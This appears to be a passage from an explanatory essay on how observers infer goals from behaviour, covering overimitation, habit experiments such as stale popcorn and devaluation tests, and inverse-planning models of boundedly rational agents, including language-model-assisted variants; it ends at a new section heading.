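Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour overimitation and tried to stop it. They first trained children aged three to five to spot useless steps, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children then watched an adult operate new objects and copied the useless steps, even after the adult had told them to do only what was necessary. Time pressure did not reliably stop them. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions an extreme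 case in which a three-year-old twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration.

Adults also copy useless steps. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened it using both necessary and useless steps while real visitors watched. Most of the children and most of the adults then copied every useless step, although nobody had offered to teach them and they did not know they were in an experiment.

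### Mistake, custom or sensible bet

Lyons and colleagues think children copy useless steps because they believe the steps work. In their view, when an adult does something to an object on purpose, a child automatically takes it to be part of how the object operates. This would explain why the warning failed, since a child who thinks a step is necessary isn't disobeying when she includes it. It also fits another of their results, which Király and colleagues describe. Four-year-olds did not copy useless steps that could have worked only without physical contact. The children seem to have applied some basic physics before accepting a step as a cause.

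The design of the puzzle box may have encouraged such mistakes. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator used one rod for both holes, and children who had just seen it fetch a sticker may have thought that poking it into either hole was useful. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* describes an experiment in which children copied less when the useless step involved a different tool. In that condition, an adult circled a bottle with a string before fishing out the reward with a pipe cleaner.

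Mistaken beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because preschoolers also copy steps they have already found to be unnecessary. Király and colleagues cite an experiment by Ben Kenward in which children did this, apparently because they thought the steps were the proper way to do it. Similarly, a child who clinks glasses before drinking doesn't think the clink makes the juice drinkable. If children see useless steps as customs, it also makes sense that their copying depends on who they are with. In another experiment that Király and colleagues describe, four-year-olds saw one adult use a useless step and another leave it out. The children copied the step less often when the efficient adult handed them the object than when the inefficient one did, but they still copied it sometimes.

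The zoo visitors had less reason to treat the steps as a custom, since they had watched only one stranger use the box. Perhaps they reasonably guessed that someone who got the reward knew what they were doing. A Bayesian model of imitation published in 2011 formalizes this reasoning by combining what the child sees the actions achieve with what she knows about the person performing them.

Suppose a child sees an adult tap a box, turn a knob and get a sticker, and thinks the tap is equally likely to be necessary or useless. An adult who knows the box would tap it, say, 95% of the time if the tap were necessary and 10% of the time if it were not. Seeing her tap it raises the chance that the tap is necessary to about 90%, since (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.90. An adult who has never seen the box and is trying things at random might tap it half the time in either case, so her tap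 is no evidence that tapping is necessary, and the chance stays at 50%.

In one experiment, preschoolers watched an adult perform several sequences of actions on a toy, only some of which made it work. The children often worked out which actions mattered, and sometimes produced a shorter sequence that they had never seen anyone perform on its own. They were more likely to copy the whole sequence when the adult presented herself as a teacher who knew the toy than when she seemed not to know how it worked, although the actions and results were the same. Automatic copying would not produce that difference. However, a child who thinks she is learning a custom might also pay more attention to a teacher, so the experiment doesn't fully show whether children copied the extra steps because they thought those steps might help make the toy work or because they wanted to do things properly.

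Several of these explanations may be right at different moments. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, a study from 2021, children copied friendly and unfriendly adults equally at first. Once they knew there was more than one way to solve the task, they preferred the friendly adult's way. They may have copied at first because they knew no other method, and chosen whom to copy only once they knew of one.

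Copying an expert is also less safe than it looks. A child who sees that an adult knows how a box works can rule out inexperience, and most errors, as the reason for an odd step, but not habit. An adult who once owned a box with a sticking lid may tap every box before opening it, even one she knows well, and a child who trusts her will learn to tap. The child would do better to see someone else open the box without tapping it, or to ask the adult what the tap is for.

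## Moviegoers who eat stale popcorn out of habit

The adult who taps every box before opening it had a reason to when she owned the one with the sticking lid. Most habits probably begin this way, with someone repeating an action because it works. Over time, familiar surroundings can come to trigger the action. *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals* (Wood and Neal, 2007) lists entering the usual place, finishing the step that usually comes before, and meeting the usual person as possible triggers. The tap looks the same to an onlooker, but it may no longer reveal much about what she wants.

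One way to test whether a person is acting out of habit or intention is to make the action less rewarding and see whether they carry on. Another is to keep the reward the same and change the surroundings. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) used both methods to study popcorn eating in *The Pull of the Past*.

### Fresh or a week old

The researchers recruited 98 people who were about to see a film at a campus cinema and told them the study was about taste in films. Each person got a bottle of water and a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old, then watched fifteen minutes of trailers. The researchers weighed each box before and after. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a campus meeting room while watching music videos. Everyone then rated the popcorn and said how often they ate popcorn at the cinema, which the researchers used to measure habit.

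In a second experiment, 89 people watched trailers at the cinema with popcorn boxes that had a handle on one side. Holding the handle kept one hand busy, so people ate with their usual hand in some sessions and with their other hand in others.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much less (or more) of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale. "Weak" and "strong" are points on a fitted line, one standard deviation below and above the average habit strength, not separate groups of people.

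| Cinema popcorn habit | Cinema | Meeting room | Usual hand | Other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 less | 11 less | 12 less | no difference |
| Moderate | 20 less | 17 less | 1 less | 6 less |
| Strong | 10 less | 23 less | 9 more | 13 less |

In the first experiment, people rated the fresh popcorn 3.6 out of 7 on average and the stale popcorn 2.7. Those with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as anyone, but at the cinema they ate about 63% of the box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale. Someone who judged only by how much they ate would conclude that they enjoyed both kinds equally. Their behavior also differs from giving in to temptation, because a smoker who gives in wants the cigarette at that moment.

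In the meeting room, people with strong habits ate only about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. So they did care about the taste, and something about the cinema had kept it from affecting how much they ate. Changing hands at the cinema disrupted only the practised movement and left all the reminders in place, but that also seems to have been enough to make them eat less of the stale popcorn.

Neal and colleagues say the habitual eaters ate equal amounts of stale and fresh popcorn, which is a little too strong. The 10-point drop at the cinema could be chance, but given its margin of error, the true drop could also be as large as the 23 points in the meeting room. The two groups were also recruited differently, since one had come to see a film and the other had answered a flyer. The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers randomly assigned which hand people used in each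 session, and the gap between hands was about 22 points for people with strong habits. However, eating with the awkward hand takes more effort, and someone eating deliberately might decide that stale popcorn isn't worth it.

### Spoiling the reward

The popcorn experiments are a loose version of the devaluation test, which the psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed with rats around 1980. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain how it works:

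1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
3. They return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and count the presses.

The lever must not deliver pellets in the last step. If it did, the rat could learn directly that pressing now brings something nasty, and even a habit would fade. Without pellets, a rat that presses less must be combining two things it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having. Rats with moderate training do press less, but those with extensive training keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

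Researchers expected long training to have the same effect on people, but only one experiment had found it. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three, then fed them one of the snacks until they wanted no more. The three-day group kept pressing the key for that snack.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits this way five times between 2011 and 2016, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant electric shocks to their wrists, and then the experimenters disconnected one of the electrodes in front of them. Two others repeated the snack experiment. In the first, the one-day group averaged about 1,900 presses during training and the three-day group about 8,600, yet both groups reduced their presses for the snack they had eaten their fill of by similar amounts. Some people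 in every experiment kept responding for the worthless result, but longer training did not make this more common.

Four laboratories then repeated the snack experiment with more than 300 people and also found no overall effect of training (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*). Many participants hardly changed their pressing, whether they had trained for one day or three. Pool and colleagues suggested that these people, particularly the more anxious ones, had formed a habit on the first day.

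A simpler possibility is that they still wanted the snack. Someone who is full of chocolate may be happy to earn more for later. To rule this out, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, used gold bars and diamonds that stood for real money, then announced that gold would now lose money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly changed how they pressed. The other 36 changed less, and they also rated the devalued reward as more pleasant than the rest did, so some of them may have misunderstood the announcement. They made up 24 of the 55 students who had trained for one day but only 12 of the 52 who had trained for three, the reverse of what we would expect if they were pressing out of habit. An observer can therefore also make the opposite mistake, and call an action a habit when the person is still trying to get the reward.

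Researchers can also test for habit by changing how people get a reward instead of spoiling it, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) did in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. At first, pressing a key earned coins 60% of the time and waiting earned nothing. Later, without warning, waiting earned coins 90% of the time. In the first of three experiments, people went from pressing in about nine seconds out of ten to fewer than four. They cut back equally on a key they had practised in 24 blocks of trials and one they had practised in six.

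These failures do not refute the popcorn result. Three days is short compared with years of going to the cinema, and de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form. People in a laboratory can also give the task their full attention. They do fall back on practised responses when experimenters force them to respond very quickly, but the same people follow their goals when they have longer to prepare. Still, the failures mean frequent repetition is weak evidence of habit, especially in someone who has time to think.

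### Why people say they drink coffee

Before the popcorn experiments, Neal and colleagues asked 22 people why they ate popcorn at the cinema, and 17 said it tasted good or gave a similar reason. That explanation does not fit people who eat stale popcorn they dislike.

Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, compared people's explanations with their behaviour more directly, by studying coffee drinking among 112 American college students. According to Miller (2022), in *Wake up and smell the habit*, the students said tiredness was about twice as important as habit in getting them to drink coffee. The researchers then recorded the students' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week, and found that habit was as strong an influence as tiredness. Offering people money for accurate explanations did not stop them from citing tiredness more often.

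The coffee records may understate tiredness as a reason for drinking coffee. Someone who drinks coffee at eight to avoid being tired at ten is acting on a goal, even though she would report being wide awake if surveyed at eight.

An online experiment with 809 adults avoids this problem because the researchers created the habit themselves. Participants recalled a happy, sad or neutral memory, then repeatedly pressed a left-hand or right-hand key. The researchers then asked them to help by doing some extra trials, and they used the same keys to answer yes or no. People who had mostly practised the key that now meant "no" refused more often than people who had practised both equally. They tended to explain their answer by their mood, which had mattered far less. This brief practice worked when three days of training for snacks had not, probably because the participants had no strong feelings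 about helping, so even a slight tendency to press one key could determine their answer.

Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) suggest that such mistakes arise when a familiar setting brings the usual action to mind and the person takes the thought for a decision of their own. Speaks's worry about Anscombe's question "Why?" was that self-deceived people give false answers. Coffee drinkers can give false answers without deceiving themselves about anything uncomfortable, and the woman who taps boxes may likewise come up with a sensible reason that has nothing to do with the old lid. Asking people what they like may be more reliable than asking them why they acted. The habitual popcorn eaters, for example, rated the stale popcorn low even after eating most of it.

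Onlookers also expect people to act on plans more than habits. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed people a map on which someone took the same route home either twice or eight times before a shortcut opened. Among those who saw the route taken twice, 94% expected the person to take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who saw it taken eight times. Real people are less adaptable than these onlookers expected. In a study of virtual mazes that Gershman and colleagues mention, most people who had repeated a route nine times missed half of the shortcuts that opened later.

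Onlookers did better with a story about a man whose new office door jams if he turns the knob anticlockwise. If his doors at home opened that way, people were slightly inclined to expect him to get it wrong, even though he had been warned. They were surer of this if he was in a hurry or had a lot on his mind, and less sure if he hesitated first. These clues are sensible, but to use them an observer has to know something about the person's past, or at least see how they go about the action.

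### Putting habit into the model

Inverse planning can allow for habit if the assumed planner has two parts. On some occasions habit decides, and on the rest the person chooses according to their goals:

P(a | s) = w D(a | s) + (1 − w) G(a | s)

Here D is a default policy, which gives the person's habitual action in each setting, regardless of what they currently want. G is goal-directed choice, for which the Boltzmann formula is adequate. The weight w is the share of occasions on which the person acts out of habit.

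Suppose a woman has coffee on 70 mornings at work and tea on 30. With β = 1, an observer who ignores habit will calculate that coffee is worth ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 more to her than tea, where ln is the natural logarithm. But if she pressed the coffee button without thinking on 60 mornings, she made only 40 real choices, 10 for coffee and 30 for tea. The difference in value is then ln(10/30) ≈ −1.10, so she prefers tea. By ignoring habit, the observer overestimates the relative value of coffee by nearly 2 and infers the wrong preference.

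| Mornings decided by habit | Coffees among her real choices | Value of coffee minus value of tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 of 100 | +0.85 |
| 20 | 50 of 80 | +0.51 |
| 40 | 30 of 60 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 of 40 | −1.10 |

Every row fits her 70 coffees equally well. As with the clerk's swapped labels, watching her longer in the same kitchen would not help tell the rows apart.

The popcorn experiments suggest instead observing her where she has no habit. Suppose she spends a month in another building and has coffee on a quarter of the mornings. If the drinks are equally good in both places, that gives the −1.10 directly, and it follows that habit decides 60% of the time in her own kitchen. The observer could also wait until the coffee machine breaks and makes undrinkable coffee. If she still pressed the button on six mornings out of ten, those would be the habitual ones. An observer who has only a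 record of past choices, such as someone's clicks on a website, can't use either method.

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, combine habits and goals differently. Their program generates the daily behaviour of simulated people by giving each possible action a score:

score = (goal weight × value) + (habit weight × habit strength)

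The simulated person takes the action with the highest score, and stress, exhaustion or mental load shifts weight from goals to habit. Suppose both weights are 0.5. Tea has a value of 0.7 and no habit behind it, while coffee has a value of 0.4 and a habit strength of 0.8. Coffee then scores 0.6 and tea 0.35, so she has coffee every morning although she would rather have tea. In the mixture, by contrast, her preference for tea shows on the mornings when habit doesn't decide. The score may suit strong habits better, but it gives an observer even less evidence of what she wants.

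### Habits that people want to have

Both formulas treat habit as separate from what the person values now, but a fair objection is that the two usually agree. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, point out that people repeat what has often been rewarded in a given setting. If the setting hasn't changed, the habit probably still gets them what they want. Gershman and colleagues add that habits take very little thought, which can be worth an occasional mistake. Wood (2017), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, argues that habits are an important means of reaching long-term goals, and rejects the older view that habits and goals conflict.

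People also set up habits on purpose. Wood and Mazar surveyed people about recycling, and according to Miller, the successful recyclers had made recycling easy for themselves, for example by keeping the bin in the kitchen rather than the garage. When one of them drops a bottle in the right bin without thinking, she is carrying out a plan she adopted earlier, which is part of what Bratman means by an intention. An observer who ignored everything she does out of habit would miss that she intends to recycle.

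A better rule is to treat a habit as evidence of what the person wanted when she formed it, and then ask what has changed. If the tea drinker took up coffee while working nights, her habit is good evidence that she wanted coffee then, but poor evidence of what she wants in the mornings now. The recycler's habit remains good evidence of what she wants as long as she has no reason to stop.

Moving house can help show which habits people still want, because it removes many of the cues at once. Neal and colleagues cite studies in which people's goals had little influence on their habits while they lived in the same place, but people seemed freer to act on their goals after they moved. A recycler who still cares will probably find room for a recycling bin in her new kitchen. If she puts bottles in with the rest of the rubbish, she may have stopped caring some time ago, or she may not have finished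 setting up the kitchen.

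## An agent that locks itself away from its goal

People who plan an action rather than act from habit can still fail to get what they wanted, because they may not plan far enough ahead. For example, someone might step out to fetch the post and get locked out because they left their keys inside. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of mistake with a puzzle in which an animated figure walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Locked doors block some of the gems, and each key works only once. In one animation, two doors stand between the figure and the red gem. The figure should collect two more keys first, but it uses the key it has on the first door and gets stuck at the second, with no way to get another key.

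As soon as the figure opened the first door, people watching this could tell that it wanted the red gem, although they knew it would never get there. A Boltzmann model assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely. When the door opened, the model's probability for the red gem fell and its probability for the yellow gem rose, because the figure could now reach only the yellow one. A helper who relied on this model would fetch the yellow gem instead of the red one the figure wanted.

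### Mazes without dead ends

Inverse planning usually uses the Boltzmann model as its planner. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed inverse planning as an account of how people make sense of one another's actions. Baker and colleagues tested it four years later in the maze experiments with the "aliens". They wrote three versions of the model. In the first, the alien has a single fixed goal; in the second, it may change its goal on the way; and in the third, it may stop somewhere before going on to its goal. They also tried a simple rule without planning, under which the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards.

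In the first experiment, people judged the alien's goal as it moved. In the second, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four complete trips and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each version's answers and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

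| Version | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best figures are very high, but they come from different versions of the model. The version that did best in the first two experiments did poorly in the third because it treated every detour as a change of mind, which gave no basis for predicting that the alien would make the same detour again. A researcher therefore has to know what kind of goal people have in mind before choosing a version.

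People were more discriminating, and were more likely to infer a deliberate stop when the detour was long or when the alien made it from several starting points. Similarly, a man who walks a few blocks out of his way going home from work may just have wandered, but if he also passes the same corner when he comes home from the doctor's and from a meeting across town, he probably has some business there.

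The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, because most of the paths headed fairly directly for a goal. It did worse when the alien's latest steps fit goals A and B equally well. If the alien had earlier gone round a wall instead of through a gap that led to B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but under the rule the two goals came out about equally likely.

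Later work applied inverse planning to more complicated goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), for example, used it to model how people judge whether one character is trying to help another or get in its way. But the mazes of 2009 had only walls, and an alien that took a wrong turn could always go back, so a mistake added a few steps at most.

### Why opening the door counts against the red gem

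The Boltzmann formula gives serious mistakes a low probability. That is usually sensible, but spending the key is about the worst mistake a figure can make if it wants the red gem, and it hardly matters if the figure wants the yellow gem.

Some invented distances show the effect. The figure stands at the first door and can either open it or turn back. If it turns back for the other keys, it can reach the red gem in 14 steps. If it opens the door, it can never reach the red gem, which the model might count as 30 steps. The yellow gem is 10 steps away if the figure turns back now and 12 if it opens the door first. With β at 0.125, the value that best fitted people's judgements in this task, a figure that wants the red gem opens the door 12% of the time, and one that wants the yellow gem does so 44% of the time. An observer who thought the two goals equally likely would, on seeing the door open,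 lower the probability that the figure wants the red gem to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.44), or 21%.

Changing β does not solve the problem. As β falls towards zero, both chances approach 50% and opening the door stops being evidence either way, but it never counts in favour of the red gem at any setting. The problem gets worse if the model treats an unreachable gem as infinitely far away. Under that model, a figure that wanted the red gem could never make this mistake, so a single move would permanently rule out the red gem as its goal.

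The formula assumes that the figure knows the value of each move but sometimes fails to pick the best one. Under this assumption, a figure that opens the door already knew that doing so would lock it away from its goal.

### A planner that stops early

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the error in the planning instead. Their simulated agent does exactly what its plan says, but its plans are short and sometimes poor. It plans as follows:

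1. The agent draws a search budget at random, which is the number of positions it will examine before it stops. This works like tossing a coin that comes up heads 95% of the time: the agent examines another position after each head and stops at the second tail. The average budget is then 38 positions.
2. It looks for a route using a noisy form of A* search, a standard route-finding method. A* gives each position s a score f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the cost of getting there and h(s) is a quick estimate of the distance still to go. Ordinary A* always examines the position with the lowest score next. The noisy form picks one at random, with low scores more likely: P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ). A larger γ makes the search more erratic.
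3. When the search reaches the goal or uses up the budget, the agent adopts the route to the last position it examined. This is often only part of the way to the goal.
4. The agent follows this partial plan, and plans again when it comes to the end or meets something unexpected.

In the puzzle, the estimate h(s) is the distance through the maze to a gem, ignoring the doors. A figure that wants the red gem therefore first examines positions that lead towards it. With a small budget, it stops before discovering that the second door needs another key, so opening the first door looks like progress. A figure that wants the yellow gem has no such reason to open the first door, because its route lies elsewhere.

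The earlier example comes out differently with this planner. In the 2021 experiment, the best-fitting coin came up heads 90% of the time, so about a third of searches ended after ten positions or fewer. Suppose the figure has to examine more than ten positions to discover the problem with the second door. It will then open the first door about 33% of the time if it wants the red gem, but only by a slip, say 5% of the time, if it wants the yellow one.

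| Assumed planner | Opens the door if it wants red | Opens the door if it wants yellow | Chance it wants red, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 12% | 44% | 21% |
| Short-sighted | 33% | 5% | 87% |

The failure is now good evidence of the goal, because only someone who wanted the red gem would be likely to make that mistake.

Short-sighted planning also better explains why an agent turns back. In one of the 2020 animations, the figure picks up a key and seems to be heading for the yellow gem, but then goes back for a second key that it needs only for the blue one. People immediately changed their guess to the blue gem, and the short-sighted planning model's estimate shifted the same way. The Boltzmann model still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because it treats walking back as a series of random missteps and assigns such a series a fairly high probability.

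### Inferring the plan along with the goal

To calculate exactly how likely a move is, an observer using this planner would have to sum over the many different plans that could include that move, which would take too long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues devised an approximation, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which keeps a limited number of guesses, or particles. Each particle combines a goal with a plan that a short-sighted agent might have made to reach it.

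As the figure moves, SIPS gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It extends a guessed plan only when the figure has passed the plan's end or departed from it. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it discards weak ones and copies strong ones. It can also recover a goal it discarded too soon, by trying a new goal or replanning from the point where a guess went wrong.

This saves a lot of computation, because the standard Boltzmann method has to calculate the best way to reach every goal from every possible state before the figure takes a step. The gem maze has about 100,000 states, counting the positions of keys and doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also used a taxi task with 125 states, a task of stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and a simulated attack on computer servers with about 10³⁰ states.

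They compared SIPS with two forms of the Boltzmann method. One sampled states at random, and the other had an unfair advantage because it received the paths in advance and could concentrate on the states on them. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first three quarters of the way along the path, and its average computing time per step.

| Task (number of goals) | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, paths given |
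|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Gems (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Words (5) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Servers (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The ordinary Boltzmann method's scores of 33% with three gems and 5% with twenty server attacks are no better than guessing. It did so badly because it had not finished its calculations, even with a limit of 250,000 rounds. When it was given the paths in advance, it ranked the true goal first slightly more often than SIPS in every task. These figures therefore show that SIPS is practical in large problems, but they are weak evidence that its theory of mistakes is better. SIPS did recognise the goal sooner in the gem maze, where it was right 74% of the time after a quarter of the path, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann method with the paths given.

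The researchers ran the methods on different computers and in different programming languages, so their times are only roughly comparable. The test also favoured SIPS somewhat, because the paths that weren't optimal came from the same short-sighted planner that SIPS assumes. When five people controlled the figure themselves, SIPS still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time with gems and 73% with words.

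The better evidence for the theory comes from comparing the models with human observers. Eight people judged ten paths through the gem maze, six of which involved detours or failures. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the Boltzmann method, even with the paths given. This was only a pilot study, but the 2021 experiments tested the idea on more people.

### Confused goals, short plans and slips

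Alanqary and colleagues kept the short-sighted planner and allowed for two more kinds of mistake. Their full model has three sources of error:

- **Goal.** The agent may temporarily pursue a garbled version of its goal, such as a misspelt word. At each step, with probability ε_g, it switches from the true goal to a garbled one, or back again if it has already switched. Otherwise it keeps the goal it has.
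- **Plan.** The agent searches with a random budget and the noisy rule P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ), as before.
- **Action.** The agent carries out the planned action with probability 1 − ε_a. If n actions are available, each of the others has probability ε_a / (n − 1). This is the model's version of a slip, such as dropping a block.

To see which sources mattered, the researchers also ran versions of the model with one of them removed, as well as the Boltzmann model.

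The first experiment used the gem maze, where goals are too simple to garble. Eighteen people, after two exclusions, watched 16 animations that paused at intervals so they could choose which gem or gems were most likely the goal. Some of the figures made no mistakes. Others took a few false steps, turned back for a key they had neglected, or locked themselves out. The full model's correlation with people's average judgements was 0.87, higher than any other version's. On the false steps alone, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model and the version without short-sighted planning. But those two did much worse than the full model on the short-sighted plans, and the version without slips did much worse than the full model on the false steps.

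In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, reading from top to bottom. The researchers analysed answers from 27 people, each of whom saw 10 of 16 animations. In one animation, the agent meant to spell "pear" but built "paer". People recognised the intended word as soon as the fourth block was in place, and remained confident when the agent later took the tower apart to correct it.

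The Boltzmann model gave more weight to words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer" than "pear" does. To turn "paer" into "reap", the agent can put the p on the table and stack the a, the e and the r on it in turn, which takes four moves. To get "pear", it has to take off the p, the a and the e and then put them back in a different order, which takes six. A person would see "paer" as a misspelling of "pear" with two letters swapped, but the model only counts the moves that remain.

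The full model again had the highest overall correlation in this experiment, at 0.86. It did best on the misspellings, but other versions did slightly better on short-sighted plans and on slips. The Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on the short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this was because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which could be mistaken for slips. So the short-sighted planner seems to matter most when a mistake is large or irreversible.

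The researchers also asked people, after each of their last two animations, whether the agent had made a mistake. People noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem maze and 70% of those with the blocks, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. Apparently, they could allow for a mistake when judging the goal even when they couldn't say what had gone wrong.

### How far to trust the fit

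The experiments were small, with 18 and 27 participants, and the researchers fitted each model's settings to the same judgements they then used to score it. The full model has four or five adjustable settings and the Boltzmann model has only one, so the full model had more room to fit by luck. Luck is probably not the main reason for its advantage, since the full model also beat the Boltzmann model under most of the other settings the researchers tried. But the best settings were very different in the two tasks. The search noise γ was 0.5 for gems and 0.02 for words, and the Boltzmann model's β was 0.125 for gems and 2 for words, so neither model could simply have carried its settings over.

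The researchers also designed the animations to contain the kinds of mistake that their model describes, but people make many others. For example, someone who wrongly thought that keys could be used twice would open the same door as someone who failed to think ahead. An observer could identify the goal correctly but misunderstand the mistake, and so remind the person to think ahead when they need to be told how keys work.

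A more serious gap is that Alanqary and colleagues did not test a simple rule like the one that did so well in 2009. A rule such as "whoever opens a door wants what is behind it" would also pick out the red gem, without any planning. The rule might work less well when the figure turns back for a key, since the gem the figure wants may then be behind the figure. Until someone makes that comparison, the puzzle is clear evidence that the Boltzmann model is wrong about people's judgements, but weaker evidence that people reason about search budgets.

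An observer who could intervene as well as watch could settle the question in a few steps by handing the figure a spare key at the second door.

### Goals that nobody listed

In the gem maze, everyone knew the three possible goals, but most observers have no list of possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list from the word task and let 100 people guess any English word of three to eight letters. Between 145 and 807 words were possible, depending on the blocks.

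Their program suggests words by completing the letters already in place, much as a phone does, and then uses inverse planning to remove words that don't fit the agent's moves. If an agent puts an i on top of "nk", the program may suggest "pink". If the agent then puts a t on top of the p, "pink" becomes unlikely, because anyone spelling it would have kept the p free. Without this check, the program would keep suggesting it.

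The researchers scored each program by how much its guesses overlapped with people's, where 1 is a complete match. Their program scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept. A program that considered every possible word scored 0.31, and one that only completed letters scored 0.30 to 0.32. The differences are small, but the researchers' program matched people most closely when it kept only two guesses at a time, which suggests that people consider only a few possibilities and revise them as they go.

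Letters are a special case, since a program can learn from a dictionary which ones tend to go together. For other kinds of goal, researchers have turned to language models. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had a language model propose 20 hypotheses about a person's tastes and estimate how likely each action would be under each one. The program then applied Bayes' rule to these estimates by ordinary arithmetic.

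In one test, the program observed four meals eaten by Alice, a simulated office worker who liked Thai and Indian food. She had Thai food once. The other three times, she ate something else because she was ill or had little choice. The program assigned 37% of its probability to two hypotheses that matched her real tastes. A language model that judged her tastes directly assigned them only 5%, and put 62% on hypotheses that she liked plain or comforting food. The program did better because it calculated what Alice would have eaten under each hypothesis. Someone who is ill may well eat plain food whatever her tastes, so the meal is weak evidence of them.

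This is a single invented story, but the method also did well on 300 questions about people searching for things in a flat. Using GPT-4, it answered 67.5% correctly, while GPT-4 alone got 34% and people got 74%.

Language models can also supply the rules of the situation, which researchers used to write by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), Ying, Truong and colleagues used the gem maze again and had a small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turn the written instructions into code. A successor to SIPS then inferred the goal. They varied the rules while keeping the animation the same. In one animation, the figure's route pointed to gem B if each key opened only one door. If keys could be reused, people thought gem A just as likely, because the key the figure was approaching would open both doors on the way to A. The program made the same adjustment.

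Across five versions of the maze, with 20 people recruited for each, the program's correlation with people's judgements was between 0.74 and 0.79. It predicted those judgements about as well as one half of the participants predicted the other half. OpenAI's o3, a much larger model working alone, did about as well on most versions, but its correlation was only 0.52 when keys could be reused. o3 and GPT-4 are now old models, and newer ones may need less help from a separate calculation.

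Other projects extend the approach. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that also decides which beliefs and goals to include in its model, and revises that choice if the results are unclear. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together. A language model predicts what the person would do under each candidate design and compares the prediction with what they did. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) discusses CLIPS, a program that combines a person's actions with their instructions, so that a vague request and an ambiguous movement can help explain each other.

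These programs can only weigh the goals that the language model proposes. If the right one is missing, Bayes' rule will favour the best of the wrong ones. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that the proposals may reflect stereotypes. There is still no general model of how people understand one another. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that each model so far describes a particular agent doing a particular task. They propose memo, a programming language with built-in terms such as "knows" and "wants". Researchers can use it to write a model for each new situation and run it quickly on graphics processors.

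A program that handles more situations does not necessarily handle more kinds of mistake. Ying and colleagues went back to the Boltzmann formula for choosing actions, so their program might well misjudge the figure stuck at the second door, unless its own estimates of distance happened to be short-sighted too. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from a few demonstrations, keeps more of the earlier idea. It represents what the demonstrator intended as a short computer program, including the order of the steps, and allows for limited planning both in choosing the steps and in carrying out the movements.

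## A walker who ends up at the doughnut shop

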